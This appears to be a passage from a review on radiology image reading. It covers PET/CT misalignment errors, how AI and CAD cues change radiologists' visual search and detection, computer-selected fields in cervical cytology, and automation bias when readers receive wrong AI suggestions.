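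In these nodule studies, readers looked for one kind of lesion. In ordinary work, a radiologist scrolling to a tumour also passes the ribs, thyroid and adrenal glands, and sometimes notices something nobody asked about. The studies can't show how often this happens, so the value of such incidental looking is unknown.

### What a reader checks on a fused image

A misaligned CT can alter the PET image itself, not just the fused display. The PET signal weakens as it passes through the body, more in soft tissue and bone than in air-filled lung. The scanner uses the CT to estimate this loss and adds it back, a step called attenuation correction. If the CT shows lung where the heart wall lay during the PET, the software adds back too little, and a healthy heart wall looks as if it had a poor blood supply.

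Sliding one layer over the other in the viewer can't repair this, because the wrong correction is already in the PET values. Someone has to realign the scans and reconstruct the PET again. The European Association of Nuclear Medicine's *EANM procedural guidelines for PET/CT quantitative myocardial perfusion imaging* require checking every heart scan for misalignment and correcting any before the final reconstruction. An assistant that receives only the finished images could flag the misalignment but not fix it.

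A reader has several ways to catch a misalignment by eye:

- She compares organ borders, best in the coronal view, where a head-to-foot shift shows. The edge of the liver or heart on PET should coincide with its edge on CT.
- She looks for a curved cold band at the base of the lung, a sign that the CT caught the diaphragm lower than it lay during the PET. *Image Registration of 18F-FDG PET/CT Using the MotionFree Algorithm and CT Protocols* describes a study that measured the shift from this band and counted anything over 10 mm as misregistration.
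- She turns the overlay off and looks for a matching lesion on the CT. *Normal Variants, Pitfalls and Artifacts in Ga-68 DOTATATE PET/CT Imaging* illustrates why with a patient whose liver metastases seemed to glow in the lung, although the CT showed no lung lesion there.
- She opens the PET without attenuation correction, which is noisier but doesn't inherit errors from the CT.

Osman, Cohade and colleagues (2003), in *Clinically Significant Inaccurate Localization of Lesions with PET/CT*, showed that uncorrected PET images can help a reader spot lesions that appear in the wrong place. They examined scans from 300 patients and used separate CT or MRI examinations to establish where the lesions were. In six patients (2%), lesions at the top of the liver appeared in the base of the right lung. None of these errors was present on the uncorrected PET images.

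*Incidental Lung Lesions on the CT Component of Oncologic FDG PET/CT*, a review of pitfalls, attributes the mismatch to the difference in timing between PET and CT. Scanners have improved a great deal since 2003, but better hardware doesn't remove this difference.

### How often the alignment is wrong

Published rates run from 2% to over 70%, mostly because researchers count different things. Osman and colleagues counted lesions that appeared in the wrong organ. *Average CT in PET studies of colorectal cancer patients with metastasis* counted any breathing artefact and reported one in 67% of 48 patients with colorectal cancer that had spread to the liver, and in 73% of 52 patients with oesophageal cancer.

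Most of those artefacts would not move a tumour into another organ, but some changed its measured uptake. In 15% of the colorectal patients and 17% of the oesophageal patients, the peak value differed by more than 20% depending on which CT the software used for the correction. Doctors may count a fall of 15 to 25% after one cycle of chemotherapy as a partial response. A change in breathing between two scans could therefore be mistaken for a response to treatment, or hide a real one.

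The clearest evidence that misaligned images lead to wrong diagnoses comes from heart scans. Gould, Pan and colleagues (2007), in *Frequent Diagnostic Errors in Cardiac PET/CT Due to Misregistration of CT Attenuation*, studied 259 consecutive patients who had a PET/CT scan of the heart's blood supply. They used electronic calipers to measure the gap between the heart's border on PET and its border on CT. In 103 patients (40%), the scan showed a region of poor blood flow that disappeared once the images were aligned. The false defect was moderate to severe in 59 of these patients.

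False defects appeared in 6 of 154 patients with a gap of 6 mm or less, compared with 97 of 105 patients with a larger gap. The difference is this sharp partly because the researchers called a defect false only if the overlay showed a mismatch in the same place. They also had no coronary angiograms (X-ray pictures of the heart's arteries) to confirm that the arteries were normal, and argued that a defect that disappears on realignment would not justify such an invasive test. They excluded patients with a real defect from the count of false ones, which lowers the 40% figure.

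The figure comes from one centre, with the equipment and breathing instructions of its time. When patients held their breath after breathing out, 56% had false defects, compared with 27% when they kept breathing through a slower CT. Gould and colleagues cite another study, of 28 patients, in which 21% had false defects, and *Effect of PET-CT misalignment on the quantitative accuracy of cardiac 15O-water PET* cites reports of misalignment in 50 to 67% of cases. The heart and liver figures don't give a rate for the former smoker's tumour, which lies in the upper lung, where breathing moves tissue much less.

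One of Gould and colleagues' patients shows why matching the borders of a single organ isn't enough. He had known heart disease and no new symptoms, but his yearly scan suggested that his heart's blood supply had become much worse. The borders of his heart matched on PET and CT, but his diaphragm was much higher on the CT, which distorted the correction around the heart. A repeat scan the next day on an older type of machine showed no significant defect. A program that measured only the heart's alignment might well have passed the first scan.

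### A hot spot that moves by 10 mm

Suppose the former smoker's PET/CT shows another hot spot, close to the diaphragm on the right. The case and the numbers are invented, but the error is the one Osman and colleagues found. All distances are measured down from a fixed mark on the scanner table.

The patient took a fairly deep breath for the CT, so the top of his liver lies at 200 mm on a scale that increases towards the feet. During the PET he breathed quietly, and the top of his liver was at 190 mm on average. The centre of the hot spot is at 196 mm on the PET. On the fused image it therefore appears 4 mm above the liver, in the lower lobe of the right lung, although it was 6 mm inside the liver during the PET. Moving the PET 10 mm towards the feet puts the hot spot back in the liver.

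The difference matters for his treatment. A second tumour nodule in another lobe of the same lung raises the stage, but some patients with one can still have surgery. Cancer that has spread to the liver is stage IV and is treated mainly with drugs.

If an assistant saved only the axial slice at 196 mm, the radiologist would see a bright spot over lung on the CT, and nothing in that slice would reveal the error. In the coronal view, she might see the cold band or notice that the liver reaches 10 mm higher on PET than on CT. She could then switch off the overlay and look for a nodule in the lung at that level. If she found none, that would support the suspicion that the spot is in the liver but wouldn't prove it, because breathing also blurs small lesions near the diaphragm. On the uncorrected PET, the spot would probably lie inside the outline of the liver. A careful radiologist would then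 ask for an MRI of the liver before anyone changed the treatment plan.

She also has to know where the correction applies. Moving the whole PET by 10 mm would align the liver but misplace the tumour in the upper lobe, which hardly moved with his breathing. If the CT is instead taken when the diaphragm is higher than its average position, a lesion at the base of the lung can appear over the liver on the fused image.

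### Checks from radiotherapy

Radiotherapy has the most detailed rules for checking alignment by eye, because its staff use aligned images to aim radiation. Task Group 132 of the American Association of Physicists in Medicine wrote the main set. As *Review and recommendations on deformable image registration uncertainties for radiotherapy applications* summarises them, staff should inspect each patient's alignment on a split screen, as a fused image or with the outlines from one scan drawn over the other. They should look at landmarks, organ boundaries and vessels.

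Some programs stretch and bend one volume to fit the other (deformable registration), rather than only moving and turning it as a whole (rigid registration). For these, the task group wants staff to check the displacement map for movements that no body could make. A deformable program can produce a good overlay by bending the anatomy into place, so the overlay alone is weak evidence that the result is right.

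The task group set a tolerance of 2 to 3 mm for the distance remaining between matching points, which is unachievable in practice according to the review. It is also much stricter than the 6 mm above which false heart defects became common, or the 10 mm that counted as misregistration in the breathing study. The tolerance should depend on the purpose, so an assistant can't report an alignment as "successful" without knowing what the clinician wants to use it for.

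*Improving patient specific quality assurance for image registration* describes a department that applied these checks to PET. Its staff use deformable registration when it is accurate and better than rigid registration. Otherwise they use rigid registration, for example when the patient's arms were up in one scan and down in the other. The *MIRSIG position paper*, from a special interest group on medical image registration, also endorses the task group's forms for requesting a registration and reporting on it, because several professions will reuse the result. Diagnostic reading is faster and usually needs less precision, so these procedures don't fully apply to it. The visual checks need little equipment, though, and would suit a radiologist who has to approve an assistant's overlay.

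### What automation would save

Moving through a volume by hand takes time, some of which is spent only on operating the viewer. *Expertise development in volumetric image interpretation of radiology residents* gives scrolling and changes of viewing direction as reasons why volumes take longer to read than single images. That extra time includes the full runs and oscillations during which readers perceive what is in the images, so it is the most that automation could save, and eliminating all of it would be a poor goal.

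Interruptions strengthen the case for software help. *Attention Was All It Needed. Now It’s Taking Ours* (Kim, 2026) cites an observational study in which radiologists had more than five interruptions an hour, which took up 18% of their working time. An assistant that restored the series, window and slice after a phone call could help the reader find her place, although no software will prevent the nearly 40% of interruptions that radiologists started themselves.

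Kim also separates the ability to verify a machine's output from the capacity to do it, since a clinician may have the expertise to spot an error but lack the time. On this view, doing every viewer step by hand carries a safety risk, because arranging windows takes time the reader could use to check the liver border. The argument works only if readers use the time automation saves for checking, and a department with a long worklist may spend it on more patients.

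The case for automation is strongest for alignment. *Hybrid cardiovascular imaging*, a European consensus statement, shows a 44-year-old man's heart scan in which automatic alignment removed a false defect. *The continual innovation of commercial PET/CT solutions in nuclear cardiology*, an article about Siemens Healthineers products, describes manual alignment as slow and notes that results vary between users and even for the same user. The manufacturer has a commercial interest in that argument, but the complaint is plausible. Its own program focuses only on the heart, so it is not designed to catch a mismatch at the diaphragm like the one in Gould and colleagues' patient.

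In 114 patients, Gould and colleagues also tried giving the software a CT averaged over several breaths. The average gap between the heart borders fell from 8.3 to 3.9 mm, but 22 patients (19%) still had a false defect, and in 8 of them the averaged CT had made the misalignment worse. The researchers fixed these cases by moving the CT until the borders matched by eye and then reconstructing the PET again. The software averaged and moved the CT and reconstructed the PET, while a person judged the fit.

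The work of comparing a CT with an older one could be split in a similar way. An assistant that aligned the two scans and scrolled them together would save the radiologist from searching for matching slices. Software can also subtract one scan from the other so that mainly the changes stand out. Any remaining misalignment would also show up as a change, so the radiologist would need the original images to tell a growing nodule from a shifted one.

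Clinicians ask for some of this help. *An Open-Source Web-Based Viewer for Disseminating Image-Derived Models* (Herz, Sunderland and colleagues, 2026) presents a simplified viewer built on 3D Slicer, the program that MedOpenClaw also controls. Surgeons and cardiologists at a children's hospital use it to study models of patients' hearts before an operation. In response to their feedback, the developers added prepared views that a clinician steps through with one click. Over a year the hospital modelled 82 cases, typically with two to four views each, and a technician needed 5 to 10 minutes to set up the views.

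The feedback was informal, and the alternative was to open several copies of the program at once, so the feedback is weak evidence on how prepared views compare with free exploration. Unlike a radiologist reading a new scan, the users already knew what was wrong with the heart and wanted to plan a repair. They could still rotate, crop and measure the model inside each view, and switch to the full program at any time, which seems a sensible feature to copy.

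The table applies this to the steps of a PET/CT reading. The third column's entries are inferences from the studies of search and misregistration, none of which tested a viewer assistant.

| Viewer step | What automation saves | What incidental looking may disappear | Which checking skill must remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the series and window | Menu work and repeated set-up | A glance at a series nobody asked for | Knowing which series exist and what each window hides |
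| Scrolling through the volume | Minutes per scan | The overall impression, movement cues, findings away from the target | Searching a whole volume unaided |
| Going to key slices | Travel between findings | The slices in between | Testing a finding on neighbouring slices and noticing which regions have no key slice |
| Aligning PET and CT | Manual shifting and differences between users | Signs that the patient breathed deeply or moved | Comparing several organ borders in the coronal view and consulting the uncorrected PET |
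| Fusing the images | Arranging layers and colours | The CT and the PET each viewed alone | Switching the overlay off and looking for a matching lesion on CT |
| Lining up an older scan | Hunting for the same level twice | Changes far from the lesion under comparison | Confirming that both images show the same lesion |
| Restoring the view after an interruption | Finding one's place again | A chance second look at slices already read | Keeping track of which parts are still unread |

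## How does a reader's search change when a machine has chosen where to look?

A viewer assistant that opens a scan at five chosen slices gives the reader a cue, which is anything that singles out part of an image before she has searched it. Radiologists already know cues from computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious spots with a box or a score. Most experiments on cues use mammograms or X-rays, where the whole image stays on the screen. A viewer assistant could have a stronger effect on the reader's search, because the slices it does not choose stay out of sight until she scrolls to them.

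A cue draws the eye to the marked spot sooner and tends to hold it there. This can leave less time for the rest of the image and change when the reader stops searching. Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024), in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, point out that people have no clear memory of where they have already looked, and that checking every item is difficult if not impossible in most circumstances. A radiologist therefore stops when she judges that she has looked enough, which may happen sooner after she examines a marked spot or when the software has marked nothing. Moher and colleagues link early quitting to how relevant the cue is to the search. If that carries over to radiology, readers will stop early more often with an assistant that usually marks real lesions than with one they have learned to distrust.

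People also tend to stop searching too soon when the target is rare, as cancer is in screening. *The message matters*, a set of experiments on CAD that only indicates whether a cancer may be present, cites earlier evidence that people search more exhaustively when told that the CAD is less accurate. But they can't simply decide to disregard a cue. In one experiment in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, researchers told people not to use the CAD marks on mammograms. People then made fewer errors when a mark was wrong, but wrong marks still led to more misses and false alarms than correct ones.

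### What eye trackers recorded

Helbren, Fanshawe and colleagues (2015), in *The effect of computer-aided detection markers on visual search and reader performance*, recorded virtual fly-throughs of 15 colons, each with one polyp, and made each video with and without a CAD mark. They tracked the eyes of 42 readers, 25 of them inexperienced. With the mark, readers' eyes began to follow the polyp after a median of 0.48 seconds instead of 0.58, and correct identifications rose from 74% to 87%. The mark generally had a larger effect on the inexperienced readers' eye movements.

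This is a clear benefit, but the mark had few ways to cause harm in this experiment. The readers watched a recording instead of steering through the colon themselves, and each colon had only one polyp, so they could not overlook a second after finding the first.

Two later experiments measured how much of the image readers covered. In one, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2025), 12 breast-screening radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer, with and without an AI system that scores suspicious regions from 1 to 100. An eye tracker used infrared light reflected from the radiologists' eyes to compute where on the screen they were looking, according to the Radiological Society of North America.

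In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays twice, once with boxes around suspected lung nodules and once without. The boxes imitated a CAD program that marks 80% of nodules and puts a false box on 20% of X-rays without nodules. The main analysis used only X-rays where the box was correct.

| Effect of the cue | Gommers and colleagues: mammograms | Matsumoto and colleagues: chest X-rays with a correct box |
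|---|---|---|
| Reading time | 29.4 to 30.8 seconds, no clear difference | 4.9 seconds longer |
| Time until the eyes reached the lesion | 3.4 to 3.8 seconds, no clear difference | 1.3 seconds shorter |
| Time spent looking at the lesion | 4.4 to 5.4 seconds | 1.3 seconds longer |
| Share of the breast or lungs covered | 11.1 to 9.5% | 10.5 percentage points higher |

In both experiments, the readers looked longer at the lesion. On mammograms, however, their coverage of the breast fell by about a seventh, while on chest X-rays they covered more of the lungs than before. The coverage percentages aren't comparable because the researchers defined coverage differently.

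Matsumoto and colleagues call their readers' pattern "find fast, verify thoroughly" and suggest that a cue's effect depends on the type of image and the task. The set-up may also have contributed, because the readers knew that the boxes had a nominal sensitivity and specificity of 80%, and such a warning can encourage a fuller search. They also read with the boxes first and without them at least two weeks later, so some of the difference could come from reading faster the second time. With only three readers, the increase in coverage is much less certain than the decrease on mammograms.

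Gommers and colleagues call the narrower search more efficient, and the accuracy figures support them. The area under the curve, the chance that a reader rates a random cancer case as more suspicious than a random healthy one, rose from 0.93 to 0.97. The radiologists caught 87.2% of cancers, up from 81.7%, although that difference could be due to chance. But these averages combine cancers that the AI scored highly with any that it scored low. The researchers raised automation bias as a possible concern, according to *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie.

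The effect of AI on a reader's search also seems to depend on experience. In *The Impact of AI on Eye Gaze Patterns in Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, Belde, Kapaj and colleagues tracked the eyes of six residents and six experienced chest radiologists on 50 X-rays before, during and after they used an AI program. They divided each image into a 7-by-7 grid, recorded the order in which the eyes visited the squares, and counted the changes needed to turn one sequence into another. The residents' sequences became much less consistent when they used the AI and stayed that way afterwards. The experienced radiologists' sequences did not change significantly.

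A search can become less consistent without becoming worse, since a good pointer should disrupt a fixed routine. The result would be more worrying if the residents had also missed more, but the abstract gives no accuracy figures. Still, the result suggests that trainees and senior radiologists can react differently to an assistant, so a department needs to test it on both.

Recent eye-tracking work on CT mainly describes unaided reading. *Visual Search Patterns in 3D Pancreatic Imaging* (2026) found that radiologists differed somewhat in how much of the pancreas they covered, though each read only a few cases. Such differences would complicate a test of a viewer assistant, because the same five slices chosen by the assistant might replace a thorough search for one reader and a cursory one for another.

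### Gains on marked lesions and losses on unmarked ones

In the experiment with chest X-rays, 96 nodules had a correct box. The three radiologists together gave 207 correct readings of these out of 288 without the boxes and 257 with them. Another 12 X-rays had a nodule but no box anywhere, and correct readings of these went from 20 out of 36 to 17, a difference too small to mean much.

But the three radiologists differed sharply. One got 8 of these 12 X-rays right without boxes and only 2 with them, while the other two did slightly better with boxes. The radiologist who did worse agreed with the software in about 95% of all cases. On the X-rays with a correct box, this radiologist covered more of the lungs and spent slightly longer than without boxes, so eye tracking on those X-rays would have given no cause for alarm.

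In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) deliberately filled a test with the AI's mistakes. Ten experienced readers from the UK's breast screening programme read 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with it. The set included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. On these, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, so a typical reader missed four or five more of them with AI than without. The order of the sessions probably doesn't explain the drop, because any memory of the first session should have helped the readers in the second.

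The readers' eye movements changed much less. On the missed cancers, they made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without, a difference that seems too small to explain the loss of nearly half the detections. The readers may have looked at many of these cancers and dismissed them because the software had not flagged them, but the published abstract gives no coverage figures to confirm this.

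The results of Taib and colleagues suggest that the mere presence of the software can lower $u$ within a single session, even in readers with a median of 14 years' experience. As in the earlier formula, $u$ is the chance that the reader's own search finds what the assistant left out. Requiring a full search would not fully prevent the drop, since a reader can search everywhere and still be too easily reassured.

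The test does not show how often such losses occur in practice, because the AI makes far fewer mistakes in ordinary screening than in a set chosen to contain them. The test is also reported in a meeting abstract that gives few details. One result goes against the idea that readers simply follow the software. On healthy women whom the AI had wrongly marked, the readers' specificity rose from 21% without the AI to 39% with it, so they rejected more false alarms.

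A larger set of cases showed a similar trade-off. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) compared how three breast radiologists read mammograms from 758 women, half of whom had cancer, with and without AI. With AI, the radiologists found 16 cancers they had missed without it, but missed 39 they had found without it. They also correctly cleared 71 more healthy women, and the average time for the two readings fell from 21 to 13 seconds.

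The AI alone flagged 69% of the cancers. The radiologists caught 81% without it and 75% with it, which suggests that using the AI moved their detection rate closer to its own. Detections fell more for smaller tumours, by 15 among invasive cancers up to 15 mm and by 6 among larger ones.

Whether this counts as harm depends on the setting. Without the AI, the radiologists had also raised suspicion about a third of the healthy women, perhaps because they realised that the set contained many cancers. In real screening, nearly all women are healthy, so calling back a third of them would be intolerable, and some of the cancers were lost as a result of reducing these false alarms. Some of the 39 lost cancers may also have carried a mark, because the software displayed marks for scores of 10 or more but flagged an examination only at 40.

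By a rough calculation, an assistant has to show more than 68% of lesions before readers find more with it than without it. This assumes that it raises detection by 15 percentage points for the lesions it shows, about the size of the gains in the colon and chest X-ray experiments, and lowers it by 32 points for those it leaves out, as in the test by Taib and colleagues. The gains and losses then cancel out when the share of lesions shown is 32 / (15 + 32).

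According to the earlier estimate, an assistant that locates 48% of lung tumours would still help a careful reader. That estimate assumed that the assistant's omissions don't worsen her own search. If they make her less alert, the assistant could do net harm even though she always searches. The true loss would probably be smaller than 32 points, because readers would soon notice that the assistant was unreliable and stop trusting it.

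### Reading a selection and then searching anyway

The best evidence that a reader can use a selection safely comes from lung cancer screening with CT, where people made the selection. In a British trial, radiographers, who normally operate the scanners, went through each scan first and stored the nodules they found. *The impact of trained radiographers as concurrent readers on performance* (Nair, Screaton and colleagues, 2017) reports that the radiologist then accepted, rejected or amended each stored nodule, and afterwards searched the scan again for any that the radiographer had missed.

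Across 369 scans, the four radiologists' average sensitivity was 77.5% when they read alone and 90.8% when they started from the radiographer's list. Half the nodules were under 4.8 mm across, about as small as the one in the former smoker's left lung. Average reading time fell from 9.1 to 7.2 minutes even with the extra search, not counting the radiographer's time. False alarms rose from 0.33 to 0.60 per scan.

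The weakest of the four readers gained the most, going from 62.2% to 84.5%, and the strongest barely changed (89.2% to 90.1%). None got worse. The gain may be somewhat inflated, because the reference list of true nodules included those that a radiographer had found and a radiologist had accepted. The radiologists also switched methods after two months instead of reading the same scans both ways.

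This arrangement is close to what a cautious department might want from a viewer assistant. The selection arrives as a list of findings in a DICOM file, the radiologist can change every entry, and nobody treats the list as complete. But the radiographers had to reach 80% sensitivity on a test set before taking part, and each had already read over 100 scans. None of the assistants tested so far has shown comparable reliability with small nodules. The radiologists also knew they were in a trial, which may have made the second search more thorough.

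AI marks produced a similar result in a randomised trial of low-dose chest CT. The news site AuntMinnie reports that researchers assigned 447 people's scans to be read with AI and 464 without. According to ReachMD, a medical education platform, the ten chest radiologists reported nodules suspicious enough to need closer attention in 16.9% of the scans with AI and 10.3% without. They took 187 seconds per scan with AI and 172 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

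There is no sign here that the marks cut the search short, but they saved no time, and recommendations for a follow-up scan doubled from 7.4% to 15.3%. Detection rose, but readers may still have looked less carefully at unmarked parts of the lungs, because gains on marked nodules could hide losses elsewhere.

Another way to protect the reader's own search is to hide the marks until she has finished it. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports that the US Food and Drug Administration requires readers to view the image first without computer-aided detection (CAD). In *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?*, Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues (2019) designed an experiment with non-experts to test whether readers who expect help later search less thoroughly the first time. If radiologists do this, delaying the assistant's selection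 would protect their search less than it seems to.

### Findings that the software was not looking for

A cue can correctly mark everything it was designed to find and still leave out the finding that matters most. For example, CAD for CT of the colon looks mainly for polyps and can miss larger masses, which are more likely to be cancer. The protocol *Population screening for colorectal cancer by flexible sigmoidoscopy or CT colonography* addresses this by having the reader check the software's marks and then quickly look through the unmarked parts of the colon for masses.

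This division of labour makes sense because a mass is easier to see on a quick pass than a small polyp. The researchers expected this method to find more than unaided reading and to take less time than reading first and consulting CAD afterwards. With a viewer assistant that shows lung tumours, the quick pass would have to cover many kinds of abnormality in many organs, and some, such as a faint liver lesion, are harder to see than the tumour.

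Radiologists also miss incidental findings when they read without software. *Identifying radiologically significant incidental breast lesions* (2025) used AI to search chest CT scans for breast lesions that the original radiologists had not reported, and describes such lesions as common but often missed. A second program that looks outside the main target could therefore help. But the study looked at ordinary readings and did not test whether a cue for something else makes readers more likely to miss a breast lesion.

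The eye-tracking experiments don't answer that either. Helbren and colleagues gave readers one polyp per colon, and Matsumoto and colleagues told theirs to assess only the lungs. For the former smoker, an assistant might show every lung nodule but no slice through a suspicious adrenal gland. Nobody has measured how often a radiologist using a viewer assistant would still notice the gland, although it would be straightforward to test by including such findings in a trial.

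### How 22 fields stand in for a slide in cervical screening

The closest precedent for a viewer assistant is cervical screening, where laboratories have long used software to choose what a person looks at. Traditionally, a cytotechnologist, a technician trained to recognise abnormal cells, moves a glass slide under the microscope until she has examined all of it. *Artificial Intelligence in Cervical Cancer Screening and Diagnosis* describes the first commercial automated system, PAPNET, which arrived in 1992. It rescreened slides that cytotechnologists had already called negative, so a person had searched the whole slide before the software was used.

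The ThinPrep Imaging System scans a slide and selects the 22 fields of view most likely to contain abnormal cells, and the cytotechnologist examines those first. She can stop there if she considers all 22 normal, but she has to screen the whole slide by hand if she sees abnormal cells in any of them. A later system, FocalPoint, selects 10 fields and also ranks slides by risk.

The rule can help when one of the 22 fields shows a mild abnormality, because the full screening it triggers may find something more serious elsewhere on the slide. But if all 22 fields look normal and the abnormal cells lie outside them, nothing prompts the cytotechnologist to look further. A radiologist who searches the full scan only when the assistant's slices show something wrong could miss abnormalities in the same way.

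Laboratories accept that risk largely because computer assistance saves time. *Cost‐Effectiveness of Computer‐Assisted Cytology in a Primary hrHPV‐Based Cervical Cancer Screening Programme*, a Dutch study, describes savings in time, staff and cost at high volumes. It reports that 10 to 20% of cytology in the Dutch programme has used computer assistance since July 2023. *Digital Imaging in Cytopathology* also lists less fatigue and more time for difficult cases as benefits, but warns that higher throughput requires new limits on workload.

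Such workload limits have to distinguish slides that a cytotechnologist viewed only at the selected fields from those she also screened in full. If both counted equally towards her daily quota, each full screening would put her behind, and she would have a reason to call a doubtful cell normal to avoid one. US workload rules count a full screening as more work than a review of the fields alone. A radiology department that measured productivity in scans per hour would create the same incentive unless it gave extra credit for scans that readers searched in full.

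The published comparisons are mostly reassuring about detection. In *Comparison of the Diagnostic Utility of Manual Screening and the ThinPrep Imaging* (Özcan, Kımıloğlu and colleagues, 2020), a researcher reviewed 1,500 archived slides by hand and with the imaging system, without knowing the earlier results. With the imaging system, high-grade findings rose by 20%, low-grade findings by 33.3% and borderline findings by 83.3%. Accuracy for borderline findings was also higher than with manual screening.

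Thrall, Russell and colleagues (2008), in *Use of the ThinPrep® Imaging System does not alter the frequency*, compared manual and automated screening over a year at their own hospital and found no change in the frequency of borderline results. They had been concerned about a shift in either direction because it would alter both the sensitivity and the specificity of the test. The finding suggests stability, but the number of borderline results could stay the same even if different patients received them.

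A newer system classifies the cells as well as locating them. In *The artificial intelligence‐assisted cytology diagnostic system in large‐scale cervical cancer screening*, a study of about 700,000 women, cytologists confirmed more than 99% of the results the AI had called normal. Cytologists reading with AI also found more precancers than those reading manually, with little loss of specificity. The 99% figure is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because most women screened have normal results, and a cytologist who already knows the AI's answer may be inclined to agree with it.

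These comparisons don't establish how often a slide is abnormal when the 22 selected fields all look normal, the figure that would matter most for a viewer assistant. They also compared screening methods rather than the screeners' skill, so they can't show whether cytotechnologists became worse at screening whole slides by hand after years of using the imaging system.

The parallel also fails because of how laboratories prepare the slides. In liquid-based cytology, the laboratory mixes the cells in a fluid and spreads them in a thin layer, so cells from one lesion can end up all over the slide. If a slide has five clusters of abnormal cells and the software has an independent 50% chance of selecting each, it would miss all five only about 3% of the time. A lung nodule lies in one place, so software with the same chance of selecting it would miss it half the time.

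The rule for a full review would also work differently in cancer imaging. Most screening slides are normal, so the cytotechnologist can often stop after 22 fields. But the former smoker's scan contains an obvious tumour, as do many PET/CT scans of cancer patients. If any abnormality required a full search, the radiologist would have to search nearly all of these scans in full. That would protect the patient with a second small nodule but leave little of the promised time saving. In a lung screening programme, where most scans show no cancer, radiologists would save more time, but a larger share of patients would have scans that nobody had searched in full.

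### The images that a sonographer keeps

In ultrasound, a person often chooses where to look. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (Elnaeem, 2026) describes how the sonographer performing the examination continuously decides which anatomy to display, what to measure and which images to record. In the United States and many other countries, a physician then interprets the recorded images and signs the report. In the UK, qualified sonographers can also issue reports.

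Medicine already accepts that a doctor may base a diagnosis on images that someone else, such as a sonographer, chose. But the sonographer can change the examination in response to what she sees and, unlike a viewer assistant, is professionally accountable for whether the record is adequate. Professional standards also require her to label each image with its location and orientation, so the doctor at least knows which parts of the body the record covers.

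Software is also starting to take over part of this selection. Elnaeem describes a study in which eight nurses with no ultrasound experience scanned the hearts of 240 patients using a program that guided their probe movements and automatically saved good images. Experts considered 98.8% of the scans adequate for judging the size of the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, but only 57.5% adequate for judging the size of the large vein that returns blood from the lower body. The study did not test whether diagnoses made from the images were correct.

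A viewer assistant has one safety advantage over both arrangements, which is that the CT volume still contains every slice the assistant passed over. The radiologist can go back and look if she has the time and a reason to. If the sonographer never pointed the probe at a lesion, the physician can't find it in the record, and the patient has to return for another scan.

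## How often do readers accept a wrong suggestion?

Besides marking where to look on an image, many programs suggest a diagnosis, a level of risk or a measurement. In studies of how readers respond when these suggestions are wrong, published error rates range from about 7% to 80%, partly because some studies count mistakes only among cases with wrong advice, while others count them among all cases.

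### A supposed AI for mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category. BI-RADS is the standard scale for breast images, and the category helps decide whether a woman goes home, comes back early for another check or has a biopsy. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

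The table combines the results with each group's size and average experience. The sizes come from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), and the experience figures from AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023).

| Group | Radiologists | Average experience | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when it was wrong |
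|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 2.8 years | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 5.4 years | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 15.2 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, an inexperienced radiologist typically gave the correct category for two or three of the 12 mammograms, and a very experienced one for five or six. Not all the errors came from accepting the AI's answer, since a radiologist could have chosen a third category or might have made the same mistake without advice. The experiment had no session without AI, as the trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging notes. So the drop from about 80% to 20% combines the benefit of correct suggestions with the harm of wrong ones.

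Wrong suggestions made up 30% of the main set, which Sánchez considers far above the error rate of systems in clinical use. This could distort the result in either direction. Radiologists who noticed several mistakes may have become suspicious, so they might follow a rare mistake more readily in practice. But no patient depended on their answers, so they may have taken less care than at work. Sánchez therefore treats the experiment as evidence that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, and does not use it to estimate how often they would follow such advice in routine screening.

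An error rate of 30% is not extreme for viewer assistants. In the best lung PET/CT result described earlier, the point the model marked missed the tumour in 52% of cases.

Another problem with the simulated tool is that the researchers chose which suggestions would be wrong. Real software may fail more often on ambiguous images, where the reader is also unsure and has less reason to object. *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification*, a study of pathologists classifying liver cancers, used a working model and measured the pathologists' accuracy with and without it. On straightforward cases, they were right 91.7% of the time when working alone, 98.2% when the model was right and 65.4% when it was wrong. On difficult cases, the figures were 76%, 94.7% and 31%.

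By a rough calculation from these figures, the model has to be right in about 80% of straightforward cases, or 71% of difficult ones, before it improves pathologists' performance. The threshold is lower for difficult cases because correct advice helped the pathologists more there. This assumes that pathologists working alone would have done equally well on the cases the model got right and those it got wrong, which is doubtful.

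### Residents with a wrong risk estimate

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 radiology residents on 15 invented breast cases. ChatGPT-4 Turbo wrote the cases, and two radiologists checked them. The residents read descriptions of the findings but saw no images. Each case came with an AI estimate of the cancer risk and a short interpretation. Some residents saw a reasonable estimate, while the others saw one that differed from it by 33 to 80 percentage points.

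Ten residents in their first three years of training recommended the right next step, such as a biopsy, in 77.3% of cases with a reasonable estimate and 45.3% with a wrong one. For cancers, their accuracy fell from 23 of 25 answers to 12 of 25. The other ten residents were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a rotation in breast imaging. Their accuracy barely changed, from 90.7% with a reasonable estimate to 89.3% with a wrong one.

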